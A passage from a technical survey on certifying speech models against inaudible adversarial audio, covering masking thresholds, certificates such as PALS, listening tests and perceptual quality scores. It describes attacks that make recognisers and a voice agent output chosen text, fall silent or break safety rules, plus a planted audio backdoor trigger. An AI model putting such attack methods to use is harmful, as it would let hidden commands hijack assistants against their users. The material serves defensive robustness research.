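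3. Calculate what each masker hides. At its own frequency, b Bark, it hides sounds up to a level 6.025 + 0.275·b decibels below its own. This limit falls by 27 dB per Bark towards lower frequencies. Towards higher ones it falls more slowly if the masker is loud, with the slope shrinking by 0.37 dB per Bark for every decibel above 40.
4. At each frequency, convert the limits from all maskers and the hearing threshold back to energies, add them, and convert the sum to decibels. The result is the global masking threshold.

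The third step is called spreading. A 70 dB masker at 1,000 Hz, or 8.5 Bark, hides sounds of up to 61.6 dB at its own frequency. The limit is 45.7 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz, and 34.6 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz. If a second masker also hides sounds of up to 45.7 dB at 1,170 Hz, the combined limit there is 48.7 dB.

At 1,000 Hz, a perturbation can have 38% of the masker's amplitude and still count as inaudible. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations had only 1% to 3% of the speech's amplitude but were often audible, because their method spread them evenly over the recording, including parts with nothing to mask them.

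Different implementations give different thresholds. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a pure tone, which is cautious because noise-like sounds hide more. Ettenhofer and colleagues distinguish between tonal and noise-like maskers, as the original model does. In the standard formulas, a noise-like masker at 1,000 Hz can hide sounds about 5 dB louder than a tonal masker of the same level can. Researchers can also shift the whole threshold by a safety margin. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) compares five ways to constrain a perturbation, including frequency masking without such a margin. A certificate would have to specify the exact version of the threshold it uses.

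### The masking-weighted ball

Shamsaie and Modarressi turn the masking threshold into a perturbation set with a sharp edge. Let Dδ(t,k) be the Fourier value of the perturbation δ at frequency k in frame t, and let θₓ(t,k) be the masking threshold of the recording x at that point, expressed as an energy. The masking-weighted ball of size η contains every δ for which

|Dδ(t,k)|² ≤ η²·θₓ(t,k) for all t and k.

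The perturbation's size in decibels is 20·log₁₀(η). At 0 dB, the perturbation may reach the masking threshold everywhere, and at −20 dB it must stay below a tenth of the threshold amplitude.

Attack papers usually enforce the threshold less strictly. Qin and colleagues, like Ettenhofer and colleagues, penalise the average amount by which a perturbation exceeds the threshold, so a successful attack may exceed it in places. A proof that covers only perturbations within the threshold would not cover that attack, even if the excess were too small to hear.

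The table compares the ball at 0 dB with three other sets. The first allows changes of up to 1% of the loudest sample, the second allows changes with an SNR of at least 40 dB, and the third allows changes that move no log-mel feature by more than 0.5. The entries follow from the definitions and from calculations for typical speech.

| Change to the recording | Do people notice? | 1% of peak | SNR | Log-mel | Masking |
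|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of every sample flipped | No | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Volume raised by 0.5 dB | Hardly ever | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hum raised from 40 to 20 dB below the hearing threshold | No | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Allowed |
| 3,300 Hz tone in a silent pause, 60 dB below the loudest component | Yes | Allowed | Allowed | Excluded | Excluded |
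| Hissy imitation with the same log-mel features | Yes | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed | Excluded |
| Steady 1,000 Hz tone made 2.8 dB louder | Yes | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Allowed |

An ideal set would allow the three changes that people miss and exclude the three that they hear, but all four sets make mistakes. The masking-weighted ball gets the last row wrong because it limits the perturbation's magnitude and ignores its phase. People can usually hear a change of about 1 dB in a steady tone. Adding a perturbation with 38% of the masker's amplitude makes the tone only 0.6 dB louder if the two are a quarter of a cycle out of step, but 2.8 dB louder if they are exactly in step and 4.2 dB quieter if they are opposed.

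Masking thresholds may not hold for optimised noise, partly because psychologists derived them largely from simple sounds, such as tones and bands of noise, whose phase had no deliberate relation to the masker. An attacker's program can choose any phase that helps the attack. Listeners can also combine faint evidence from many frequency bands, so a perturbation just below the threshold in all of them may be audible. Listeners have picked out some recordings in which attackers used masking thresholds to hide the perturbation. Keeping the perturbation further below the threshold would help, but only listening tests can show how far below it has to be.

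### A set that moves with the recording

The shape of the masking-weighted ball depends on the recording at its center, which breaks a symmetry that certificates often rely on. An L2 ball has the same shape around every recording, so if a recording y lies in the L2 ball around x, then x lies in the L2 ball of the same radius around y. This symmetry lets an access system draw a conclusion about the original recording from the one it receives.

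With masking, that conclusion can fail. Subtracting a 61.6 dB perturbation from the 70 dB tone at the same frequency lowers the tone to 65.8 dB and the threshold around it by the same 4.2 dB, to about 57.5 dB. The perturbation is inaudible according to the original recording's threshold. Restoring the original also takes a 61.6 dB change, but this is audible according to the perturbed recording's lower threshold, so the original lies outside the perturbed recording's ball.

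Smoothing has a related problem, because its theorem requires the same noise distribution for the original and the perturbed recording. Hong and colleagues, whose method can fit the noise to each input, calculate the noise levels from the clean input and keep them fixed for every perturbed version during certification. The proof is then valid, but only for a classifier whose noise levels come from the clean recording. If a deployed system receives a recording that is already perturbed and calculates the noise levels from it, the system runs a slightly different classifier, which the proof does not cover. Using the same noise for all recordings avoids this problem, but the noise can then no longer be fitted to each recording's masking threshold.

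### Volume and listeners

A sound file does not specify sound pressure, so applying the hearing threshold requires assuming a playback volume. Qin and colleagues set the loudest component at 96 dB, which is loud compared with ordinary conversation at around 60 dB. Turning up the volume makes faint perturbations easier to hear, but louder maskers also hide more at higher frequencies, so a loud setting is not necessarily cautious.

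Suppose the 96 dB component is a masker at 1,000 Hz. The model then allows a perturbation of 75 dB near 1,350 Hz, two Bark higher. If a listener plays the file 36 dB more quietly, the masker drops to 60 dB and the perturbation to 39 dB. The model's threshold near 1,350 Hz is then about 13 dB, so the perturbation is 26 dB too loud unless another part of the speech hides it. Neither a high nor a low assumed playback level is therefore safe at every frequency.

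The printed formula is also ambiguous about the span over which to take the maximum. Read literally, it takes the maximum within each frame, which would put the loudest component of every frame at 96 dB, whether the frame contains a whisper or a shout. Taking the maximum over the whole recording avoids this. The two readings can give very different thresholds for quiet passages.

To support the developer's claim that no inaudible noise can change the output, the set has to contain every perturbation that would be inaudible for at least one ordinary listening volume. It is therefore larger than the set for any single volume.

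Differences between listeners enlarge the set in the same way. The formula for the hearing threshold describes somebody with good hearing, and many people, especially older ones, hear high frequencies much less well. A guarantee based on the most sensitive listeners covers the smallest set of perturbations, and a customer with hearing loss would not hear many of the perturbations outside it. A guarantee for every customer has to cover whatever the least sensitive customer cannot hear, including some sounds that are obvious to everyone else.

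### Overlapping frames and long recordings

In the calculation above, almost every sample belongs to four frames, so one second of speech has 16,000 samples but its 28 full frames contain 57,344 numbers. Most tables of that size do not correspond to any waveform, because overlapping frames would give different values for the samples they share. A bound-propagation proof that let each Fourier value vary independently within its limit would also cover these impossible perturbations, which would loosen its bounds. Attackers have a milder version of this problem. Shamsaie and Modarressi clip each value to its limit and convert the table back to a waveform, but the new waveform's Fourier values can exceed the limits again.

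Long frames also make the threshold less precise in time. A frame of 128 milliseconds can contain both the end of a pause and the start of a loud vowel. The model calculates one threshold from the energy of the whole frame, so it may allow noise in the pause, where nothing hides it. Audio engineers call this pre-echo. Neighbouring frames that contain only the pause impose stricter limits, which reduce the problem but do not remove it.

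Smoothing's guarantee would still weaken as recordings get longer, even if the noise matched the ear perfectly. If the noise has energy equal to the masking threshold in every band, a perturbation that reaches the ball's 0 dB limit everywhere has about the same total size as the noise. But even when the model gives the same output for all 10,000 noisy copies, smoothing certifies only changes at least 32 dB smaller than the noise for one second of speech, or 42 dB smaller for ten seconds.

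The noise would have to exceed the masking threshold by the same amounts to cover the whole ball. At a masker's own frequency, the threshold is only about 6 to 12 dB below the masker. The noise for a one-second clip would therefore be at least 20 dB louder than the strongest components of the speech, and no recogniser could transcribe the result.

### Noise shaped like the masking threshold

Shaped noise can still be useful as an empirical defence. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* found that even when the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence, ordinary Gaussian noise gives reasonable protection only if it is loud enough to damage the model's performance. Shaped noise might do less damage because it is hidden under the speech.

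*Towards a Certified Defense for Audio Adversarial Examples*, a conference talk (Mendes, 2019), presented a certificate as the goal. *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise* (Mendes and Hogan, 2020) then described a defence without one. The defence calculates the masking threshold θ of each incoming recording. For each frequency in each frame, it draws a random number from a normal distribution with mean 3kθ and standard deviation kθ, where k sets the strength of the noise. It adds this number to the Fourier magnitude and leaves the phase unchanged. When k is one sixth, the noise ranges roughly from zero to the threshold.

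Mendes and Hogan tested the defence on attacks made with Qin and colleagues' method and compared it with MP3 compression and quantisation, which rounds every sample to a multiple of 256. The table gives word error rates. The first column compares the output for attacked recordings with the attacker's text, so a high value means the attack failed. The other two columns use the correct text, so lower is better.

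| Defence | Attacked, against attacker's text | Clean, against correct text | Attacked, against correct text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 132.4% | 6.4% | 14.6% |
| Quantisation | 134.6% | 4.9% | 10.0% |
| Masking-shaped noise | 135.3% | 3.1% | 19.4% |

All three defences stopped the recogniser from outputting the attacker's chosen text. The shaped noise damaged clean speech least but was the worst at restoring what the speaker had said. The paper reports the setting for this result as k = −1.50, which must be the logarithm of k, since a standard deviation cannot be negative. With much weaker noise, the recogniser returned no text for attacked recordings, which would suit an attacker who only wanted to silence the assistant.

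Mendes and Hogan did not test attacks adapted to their defence. They expected the defence to withstand such attacks because it is random, like certified image defences. But the smoothing theorem that guarantees those defences requires the same noise distribution for every input. It does not apply here because the noise depends on the incoming recording, which the attacker controls, and its direction follows the recording's phase. Mendes and Hogan themselves outline the obvious adaptive attack, which optimises a perturbation against many random draws of the noise at once.

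They also argue that norm-based certificates are ineffective against masked perturbations, because those are strong in a few places instead of weak everywhere. However, every masking-weighted ball fits inside some L2 ball, so a large enough L2 certificate would cover it despite the difference in shape. The difficulty is certifying a ball that large. For a recording of a steady 1,000 Hz tone, the L2 certificate has to reach an SNR of 8.4 dB or lower, whereas Park and colleagues' strongest keyword certificates had a median of 65.92 dB.

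### PALS

Shamsaie and Modarressi's preprint of September 2026 is the most direct attempt to combine masking with certification. Their method, psychoacoustically aligned latent smoothing (PALS), protects a dialogue agent modelled on Moshi. The agent's codec turns each frame of sound into 512 numbers, called a latent frame, before choosing the codes that the language model takes as input. During training, PALS adds noise with the spectrum of the masking threshold to the waveform. It also adds noise to the latent frames, strongest in the directions in which frames with the same first code normally differ. A penalty discourages changes in the agent's reply caused by the noise.

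The deployed version, PALS-Train, adds no noise when it runs and has no certificate. Shamsaie and Modarressi attacked it with full knowledge of the defence and perturbations of up to 0 dB:

| Attacker's goal | Success against undefended agent | Success against PALS-Train |
|---|---|---|
| Make the agent give a chosen reply | 91.7% | 8.3% |
| Silence the agent | 88.4% | 11.2% |
| Make it break its safety rules | 76.2% | 9.1% |

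The codec switches abruptly between codes, which makes gradients unreliable and can make a defence look stronger than it is. But the attacks worked through the same codec on the undefended agent, so unreliable gradients are unlikely to explain the whole improvement.

Without the waveform noise in training, the success rate for a chosen reply was 14.9% instead of 8.3%. Shamsaie and Modarressi take this as evidence that the masking shape matters. But they removed the noise instead of replacing it with unshaped noise of the same strength, so the benefit may come from adding noise of any shape to the waveform.

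### The latent certificate

A second version, PALS-Certify, runs the agent on 1,000 noisy copies of the latent frames. An outside model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the replies into nine categories of intent, and the most common category wins. Let the matrix Σ describe how strong the noise is in each direction and let σ be its overall scale. If the winning category has a probability of at least p, and p is above one half, the theorem guarantees that a change δz to the latent frames cannot alter the winner as long as

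‖Σ^(−1/2)·δz‖₂ ≤ σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

The certified region is an ellipsoid that extends further in directions where the noise is stronger, like the stretched balls for images. The proof rescales the coordinates so that the noise is equally strong in all directions, then applies the theorem of Cohen and colleagues. The proof still holds when the codec chooses its codes, because the theorem holds for any processing after the noise is added.

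With σ at 0.25 and 1,000 copies, the largest possible radius is 0.616. PALS-Certify certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5. By calculation, that radius requires at least 991 of the 1,000 copies to agree.

The paper's results table lists this as an L2 radius, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. A round L2 ball has to fit inside the ellipsoid, so the direction with the least noise limits its radius. To reach 0.5 under a ceiling of 0.616, the noise in that direction would have to be at least 81% as strong as the average. Yet Shamsaie and Modarressi describe the latent space as "strongly anisotropic", meaning its variation differs greatly between directions, so the 47.0% probably refers to the ellipsoid.

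The same table gives 31.5% for a system that adds noise to the waveform. That system's certificates cover waveforms, and the paper does not explain how it converted them to a latent radius. The lead of 15.5 percentage points therefore means little without that explanation.

### From latent frames back to sound

A developer cannot tell from a radius in the latent space how much noise the agent can tolerate in a recording. Shamsaie and Modarressi convert the maximum radius of 0.616 to a budget of about −26 dB in the masking-weighted ball, or about a twentieth of the masking threshold's amplitude. The same conversion would give about −28 dB for the radius of 0.5, at which they certified 47.0% of decisions. Their attacks ranged from −20 to 0 dB, so the certificate covers none of them.

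The conversion needs an upper limit on how much the codec's encoder can magnify a change. Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated this magnification on 10,000 five-second segments and got a median of 2.4 and a 95th percentile of 3.7. They used 3.7 as the limit, although one segment in 20 exceeded it. The method also measures the encoder's slope at individual recordings and can miss a steeper slope nearby. They call the step "heuristic, not a hard guarantee" and suggest building an encoder with a provable limit.

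Even if 3.7 were a proven limit, −26 dB would be too high. The encoder's factor limits the L2 size of the latent change, so the calculation should use the radius of the largest ball that fits inside the ellipsoid. That radius equals 0.616 only if the noise is equally strong in all directions. If the weakest direction had half the average noise, the radius would be 0.308 and the budget about −32 dB.

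A corollary in the paper links the certificate to masking, but only weakly. It states that a perturbation below the masking threshold cannot change the decision if the latent change it causes lies inside the ellipsoid. The theorem already guarantees this for any perturbation that meets this condition. A developer needs to know which inaudible perturbations stay inside the ellipsoid, and only the estimated factor addresses that. PALS therefore uses a model of hearing to shape the training noise, but the codec determines the shape of the certified region.

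The guarantee is also limited to PALS-Certify, which needs 1,000 runs per decision, and does not cover the agent that Shamsaie and Modarressi would deploy. They warn that an attacker could plant something early in a dialogue and exploit it later. A certificate for the later turn would not rule this out, because it takes the earlier conversation as given. The certificate also covers only the category of a reply, so an attack could still change the name of a payment's recipient.

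All the results come from Shamsaie and Modarressi themselves, so a developer should want independent replication before relying on them. Repeating the training would take about five days on 32 H100 graphics cards. The certified figures should be easier to check because the paper refers to a released certification program, but checking them would also require the trained model and the same version of the judge.

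## Listening tests and automatic quality scores

A masking threshold predicts which sounds people will not hear, and since 2018 researchers have checked such predictions by playing people the recordings. However, they have asked listeners different questions and reported all the answers as "imperceptibility". In the strictest tests, listeners usually pick out the altered recording more often than chance, even when the attacker has used a model of hearing. Much of the software used in place of listeners comes from telephone engineering, and attackers can fool some of it too.

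### Three meanings of "imperceptible"

Papers call a perturbation imperceptible if listeners

- cannot tell the altered recording from the original,
- hear noise but suspect nothing, or
- hear a sound but not the words hidden in it.

A developer who claims that no inaudible noise can change an assistant's output needs the first meaning. The other two allow much louder sounds, so their perturbation sets are much larger.

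*A Systematic Study of Cross-Modal Typographic Attacks on Audio-Visual Reasoning* (2026) mixed misleading speech into videos to confuse Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a model that answers questions about sound and pictures. The study also asked 16 people separately whether they noticed an added voice and whether they understood it.

| Volume setting | Ratings that noticed a voice | Ratings that understood every word | Attack success on the model |
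|---|---|---|---|
| Muted | – | – | 18.3% |
| 0.05 | 22.7% | 0% | 21.9% |
| 0.25 | 69.6% | 4.3% | 32.3% |
| 2 | 100% | 82.6% | 54.7% |

At a setting of 0.25, the words stayed hidden about 96% of the time, but the voice was audible about 70% of the time. At the quietest setting, where most people noticed nothing, the attack gained less than four percentage points over silence. However, the attack used ordinary speech, and an optimised perturbation of the same loudness could do much more.

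### Hidden words

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used masking thresholds to hide sentences in recordings, then asked 22 people to type what they heard. The listeners wore headphones in a soundproofed chamber and could repeat each clip as often as they liked. Their word error rate was 12.61% on the altered speech and 12.59% on the originals. When they heard the perturbation alone, none of them recognised any speech.

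Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, surveyed 25 people online about each of six recordings. They asked whether anything sounded abnormal, then whether the listener heard any words, and then which of eight phrases was in the recording. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose the right phrase, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. Yakura and Sakuma conclude that their recordings "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable. The first claim follows from the answers about words, but the second doesn't. Qin and colleagues point out that one of the perturbations had a higher magnitude than the original audio.

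It would be hard to base a proof on whether people recognise the attacker's words, because the perturbation set would have to include every sound in which they don't, including loud static.

### Noise without suspicion

In *SirenAttack* (2019), online listeners correctly recognised 93.5% of clean commands and 92.0% of altered ones, and nobody heard the command the attacker wanted the model to recognise. But 38.5% of participants found the altered clips a little noisy, and another 10.5% found them noisy. The paper calls the attack stealthy because few listeners attributed the noise to the clips themselves.

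Recent attack papers are more open about this. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026), which attacks the software that turns speech into codes for a language model, claims only that its noise does not spoil normal use of the recording. The paper compares the noise to that of a typical café or street. Listeners gave the attacked speech an average quality score of 3.01, just above the 3 that the paper treats as acceptable.

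Whether listeners find a sound suspicious depends heavily on what they expect to hear. *GhostPrefix* (2026) tests an attack that plays a short sound before somebody speaks. Twenty people rated how natural and how unusual these sounds seemed among clips of traffic, alarms and door knocks. The researchers had told them that all the clips were normal recordings of everyday sounds. A favourable rating under those instructions is weak evidence of how a person at home would react to an odd noise just before the door unlocks.

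Whether listeners hear noise in a clip also depends on the other clips in the test. Qin and colleagues asked online listeners whether single clips contained any background noise. Listeners reported noise in 19% of clean clips when the alterations to other clips were subtle, but in only 6% when many of the altered clips were obviously noisy. Qin and colleagues think the contrast made the clean clips easier to recognise. A perturbation could therefore sound as clean as the original in one test but not in another.

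### Telling the recordings apart

The same study shows how much the question listeners are asked matters. Qin and colleagues recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and excluded three who failed control questions. Each person wore headphones, could replay the clips, and completed 20 tasks of a single type.

| Question and answer counted | Clean audio only | Carlini and Wagner's attack | Qin and colleagues' masked attack |
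|---|---|---|---|
| Does this clip contain noise? Yes | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Which of these two is the original? Correct | 50% (chance) | 82% | 66% |
| Are these two clips identical? No | 15% | 76% | 24% |

Masking clearly helped the attacker. Qin and colleagues describe their examples as effectively imperceptible, and on the first question the masked clips did not differ significantly from clean ones. The researchers consider that question the most realistic because a victim rarely has the original for comparison. The second question, however, is the one that tests whether the perturbation is inaudible. If people guessed whenever they heard no difference, a score of 66% means they heard a difference in about a third of the pairs.

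The masked perturbations were easier to hear when Qin and colleagues made them strong enough to survive simulated room echo. Listeners reported noise in 83% of the altered clips and identified the original 89% of the time.

Schönherr and colleagues also ran a quality test with 30 people, again in the soundproofed chamber. Each person compared several versions of a recording with the original and rated each from 0 to 100. The versions included an unlabelled copy of the original and one made without masking. The researchers discarded the answers of three people who could not rate these two sensibly. Listeners rated the masked versions above the unmasked one but usually below the original. The exception was a recording of twittering birds, where the masked versions often scored above 80, close to the original.

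These ratings do not refute the masking model, because the perturbations exceeded its thresholds. Even at the strictest setting, the noise in speech was about 3 dB too loud on average, since changing one frequency also disturbs its neighbours. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* nevertheless responds to such findings by lowering every threshold by 12 dB, to a quarter of the amplitude. In its test with audio and multimedia experts, the noise was generally imperceptible, though this varied by listener and recording. This 12 dB reduction is still about 14 dB short of the −26 dB that Shamsaie and Modarressi estimate for their certificate, although the two papers calculate the thresholds differently.

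*GhostWord* (2026) reports on a backdoor, a weakness that an attacker plants during training and later triggers with a faint change to one word. Twenty people each listened to 50 altered clips and tried to identify the changed word from three candidates, with "None" as a fourth option. They were right 42.4% of the time, which the paper calls only modestly above random guessing. Guessing among four options would give 25%, and over 1,000 answers chance would practically never produce a gap that large. The trigger is therefore not inaudible, though it is hard to locate, as the paper says. If listeners picked at random whenever they heard nothing, they heard the change in about 23% of trials. If they chose "None" instead, the figure is higher.

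### One perturbation at three recording levels

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, tested the usual distance measures. They made universal perturbations, each meant to fool a keyword spotter on any recording of a given command. Earlier attack papers had accepted perturbations at least 32 dB below the peak of the speech, and for every spoken command, more than 89% of the altered clips met that limit.

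Eighteen people then took an ABX test, in which a listener hears the clean and altered clips as A and B and then says whether a third clip, X, matches A or B. Vadillo and Santana grouped the clips by how loud the original recording was, with six listeners and 36 trials for each level.

| Level of the original | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
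| Medium | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

The peak measure did not reflect this because most of a one-second command clip is quiet. In about half of the clips, the perturbation's average level outside the spoken word was less than 20 dB below the background's.

The listeners also judged whether single clips sounded artificially altered. In quiet recordings, they rated 86.9% of the altered clips as slightly or clearly artificial, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. In loud recordings, they rated the altered clips as slightly less artificial than the clean ones. They still recognised the commands at every level, with 13 errors in 216 answers. The later journal article, by Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), increased the number of listeners to 36 and again found the conventional measures unreliable.

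### What a null result shows

Vadillo and Santana conclude that listeners cannot distinguish the altered clips from the clean ones at the high level, but 36 trials are too few to establish this. The confidence interval includes a score of 72%, which listeners would reach by hearing the noise in 44% of trials and guessing in the rest.

Small tests often miss real differences. Suppose a listener would choose correctly 65% of the time in the long run. The calculations in the table show how many correct answers a two-choice test needs for significance at the 5% level, and how often this listener would reach that number.

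| Trials | Correct answers needed | Chance that the test detects the listener |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 8% |
| 20 | 15 | 25% |
| 36 | 24 | 49% |
| 69 | 42 | 80% |

A 20-trial test therefore misses this listener three times out of four. *Hearing's Blind Spots* (2026) reports a test with even fewer trials. The author, who was the only listener, compared intact synthetic speech with versions from which software had deleted part of the sound, and got five out of six right with 30% deleted and one out of six with 50% deleted. These results don't show that deleting more made the change harder to hear, and the author says the pilot is too small to set a safe limit.

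To support a claim of inaudibility, researchers have to choose a score they would accept as practically the same as guessing, say 55%, and run enough trials to rule out anything higher. If listeners really are guessing, it takes about 600 trials to have an 80% chance of ruling out scores above 55%.

An average can also hide a listener who reliably hears the noise. Vadillo and Santana's six listeners at the high level averaged 20 correct answers out of 36. If one of them had heard the noise every time and the other five had guessed, the average would have been 21.

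Proving that people can hear a change is much easier than proving that they can't. *Dompteur* (2021) describes a defence meant to force attackers to make audible changes, so its listening test only had to find a difference, which it did.

For a certificate, the choice of perturbations is a bigger problem than the number of trials. Every test above used perturbations from a few attacks, while a perturbation set contains infinitely many. Six hundred trials with one attack's noise cannot show that people would miss the most audible perturbation in a masking-weighted ball, or that they would hear every perturbation outside it.

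### Rooms, headphones and crowds

Online studies are cheap, but researchers don't control participants' hearing or equipment. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that claims of imperceptibility need stricter conditions, such as a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. It used Mechanical Turk only to ask whether its recordings were plausible. The lack of control mainly weakens findings that listeners heard no difference. Qin and colleagues' listeners heard differences with whatever headphones they owned, so better equipment would probably have raised their scores.

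Showing listeners a clip's waveform is a flaw that is easier to avoid. Ettenhofer et al. asked 25 colleagues and friends to judge clips through an embedded SoundCloud player, which displays a small waveform. A listener could in principle have seen noise in a pause without hearing it.

*From Inaudible Inputs to Model Failures* (2026) has a larger and more careful design. In it, 112 students listened through either headphones or a loudspeaker, at a volume fixed within each session, and rated audibility on a seven-point scale. All the perturbations had the same energy, so any difference in the ratings came from the type of noise. But the paper concerns low-frequency noise, which many small loudspeakers barely reproduce. A low rating from a loudspeaker listener may reflect the loudspeaker's limits more than the listener's hearing, and a customer with a subwoofer might hear the attack clearly.

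### Scores from telephone engineering

Running 600 trials for every new perturbation is impractical, so many researchers use software that predicts listeners' judgments. The best known is PESQ (Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality), which telephone engineers developed to rate networks and codecs. It aligns the original and degraded recordings in time, estimates the loudness of each in every frequency band, and converts the differences into a score of up to 4.5. Its successor, POLQA, extends the approach to internet calls and wider frequency ranges. ViSQOL, also designed for calls and codecs, compares small patches of the two spectrograms, much as an image-quality measure does with two pictures.

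*Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks* (Szurley and Kolter, 2019) used PESQ explicitly to avoid listening tests. Szurley and Kolter altered 100 recordings so that the recogniser DeepSpeech transcribed each of them as "open the door", first with an ordinary L2 limit and then with an added penalty based on masking thresholds. The penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB (about 2.4 times as much noise energy), but PESQ rose from 3.3 to 4.0.

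The noisier recordings probably do sound better, as their PESQ scores indicate, since Qin and colleagues' listeners also preferred masked noise. But PESQ itself accounts for masking, so an attack that optimises masking will raise the score partly by construction. Szurley and Kolter write that a listener would hear no difference at a score near 4.5, but they did not test this with listeners.

PESQ also measures quality, which can be good even when noise is audible. *TransferBreaker* (2026) reports a PESQ of 3.0 and an intelligibility score (STOI) of 0.97 out of 1 for perturbations at 27 dB, yet says that the hiss may be faintly audible between words. Neither scale has a point at which noise becomes audible, so a researcher who wanted a perturbation set with a sharp boundary would have to choose a cutoff and justify it with listening tests.

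An attacker can also exploit the formulas. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* tried to make noise-removal software output a chosen sentence, using STOI to measure how intelligible that sentence was. Some attacks succeeded according to the scores even though people did not hear the sentence. The researchers could not use PESQ because its owners refused them an academic licence. Anyone checking a certificate that depended on PESQ would face the same licensing problem.

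### Distances learned from listeners

DPAM, by Manocha and colleagues, comes closer to measuring whether people can hear a perturbation. They played people pairs of recordings with small differences, asked whether the two sounded the same, and trained a neural network to predict the answers. Its distance is therefore based on just-noticeable differences, the smallest changes that people detect. Its successor, CDPAM, adds training meant to make the distance work on unfamiliar kinds of sound.

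*Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2025) compared CDPAM and other measures with human judgments. Two hundred volunteers listened to altered ten-second music clips on their own headphones and chose which of two versions sounded more like the original. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with their choices, which is 1 if the measure puts the clips in the same order as the listeners and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

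| Measure | What it compares | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CDPAM | Learned features of speech | 0.22 |
| SNR | Energy of signal and noise | 0.26 |
| PEMO-Q | Output of a model of hearing | 0.31 |
| Log-spectral distance | Logarithms of the spectra | 0.32 |
| Fréchet distance with MERT | Features from a large music model | 0.44 |
| PAMT | MERT features retrained for this task | 0.65 |

CDPAM did worse than SNR, a plain energy ratio, but this result may not carry over to adversarial noise in speech. CDPAM was trained on speech, and Liu and colleagues tested it on music. They used random noise, pitch shifts of up to five semitones and speed changes of up to 20%, none of them optimised against a model. The pitch and speed changes also put SNR at a disadvantage because they alter the waveform so much. The comparison did not include PESQ, POLQA or ViSQOL, so it does not show how well those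 metrics agree with listeners on adversarial noise.

PAMT, Liu and colleagues' own measure, was trained on the kinds of change used in the test. During training it also takes the type and strength of the perturbation as an extra input, and the paper does not explain what replaces this information when an unknown attacker made the recording. Even with these advantages, PAMT's correlation is 0.65, so it still puts many pairs in the wrong order. Vadillo, quoted in the University of the Basque Country's *How to fool audio models for AI*, considers a general mathematical measure of auditory perception an open problem, and expects different types of sound to need different measures.

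### Learned distances in a proof

A learned distance is itself a neural network, so an attacker can fool it too. When the denoising researchers tried optimising their attack against learned scores of speech quality and against Whisper's word error rate, the attack produced noise that fooled the scoring network without making the speech unintelligible. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) deliberately changed a network's quality ratings with small perturbations. In its listening test, 35 people compared 21 altered pairs and 9 identical ones to check that the changes were imperceptible. Retraining the network on attacked recordings cut the change in its ratings by more than half but did not eliminate it.

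Image researchers have the same difficulty with LPIPS, a widely used distance that compares the features two pictures produce inside an image classifier, weighted to match people's judgments. It follows human judgments of similarity better than a pixel norm does, but it shares the classifier's weaknesses. The set of pictures within a small LPIPS distance of an original also has no simple shape that a verifier could pass through another network.

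Limiting the Lipschitz constant of the distance network would keep small perturbations from changing the features much, but some much larger perturbations might also barely change them. A certificate for a small L2 ball would not cover those larger perturbations, even though the perturbed audio is close to the original under the learned distance.

The design of Liu and colleagues' music classifiers allows a way around this. The classifiers take PAMT's features as input, averaged over the clip into a list of 128 numbers. If a developer certified such a classifier for a ball of radius 0.1 around those numbers, the proof would cover every recording within a PAMT distance of 0.1, however large the change to the waveform. Liu and colleagues did not attempt this certification. They trained the classifier on attacked examples within a PAMT limit, which raised its accuracy at recognising genres under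 attack to 46.5%, compared with 33.0% for training with an ordinary norm.

The certificate would be valid and easy to compute, with only 128 inputs. But an attacker could look for an inaudible change that moves PAMT's features by more than 0.1, and the proof would not apply to it. Averaging over time creates the opposite risk, because a short, loud click might hardly affect the average and so count as no change. SNR has the same problem.

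## Attack experiments that test the choice of distance

Attack experiments are another way to judge a perturbation set. If a researcher can change a recording so that people still hear ordinary speech but the model fails, and the change lies outside the set, then a certificate for that set doesn't cover an important kind of failure. Since 2018, attackers have moved from faint added noise to changes too large to fit in any small ball around the waveform. Researchers can still prove robustness to some of these changes, mainly those described by a few parameters.

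### The decibel scale of 2018

Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, took their measure of size from image research, where most attacks limited the largest change to any pixel. They used the peak scale on which Ryou and colleagues later reported PROVER's certificates:

dBₓ(δ) = 20·log₁₀(max|δ|) − 20·log₁₀(max|x|).

"Audio Adversarial Examples: Targeted Attacks on Speech-to-Text" (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) tested an attack on Mozilla's version of the recogniser DeepSpeech, using 100 recordings with ten target sentences for each. The attack produced the exact target every time. The mean distortion was −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak was 2.8% of the speech's. The 95% interval was −15 to −45 dB, or about 18% to 0.6%. Making the recogniser transcribe speech as silence took less than −45 dB, while making it transcribe classical music as a sentence took −20 dB on average.

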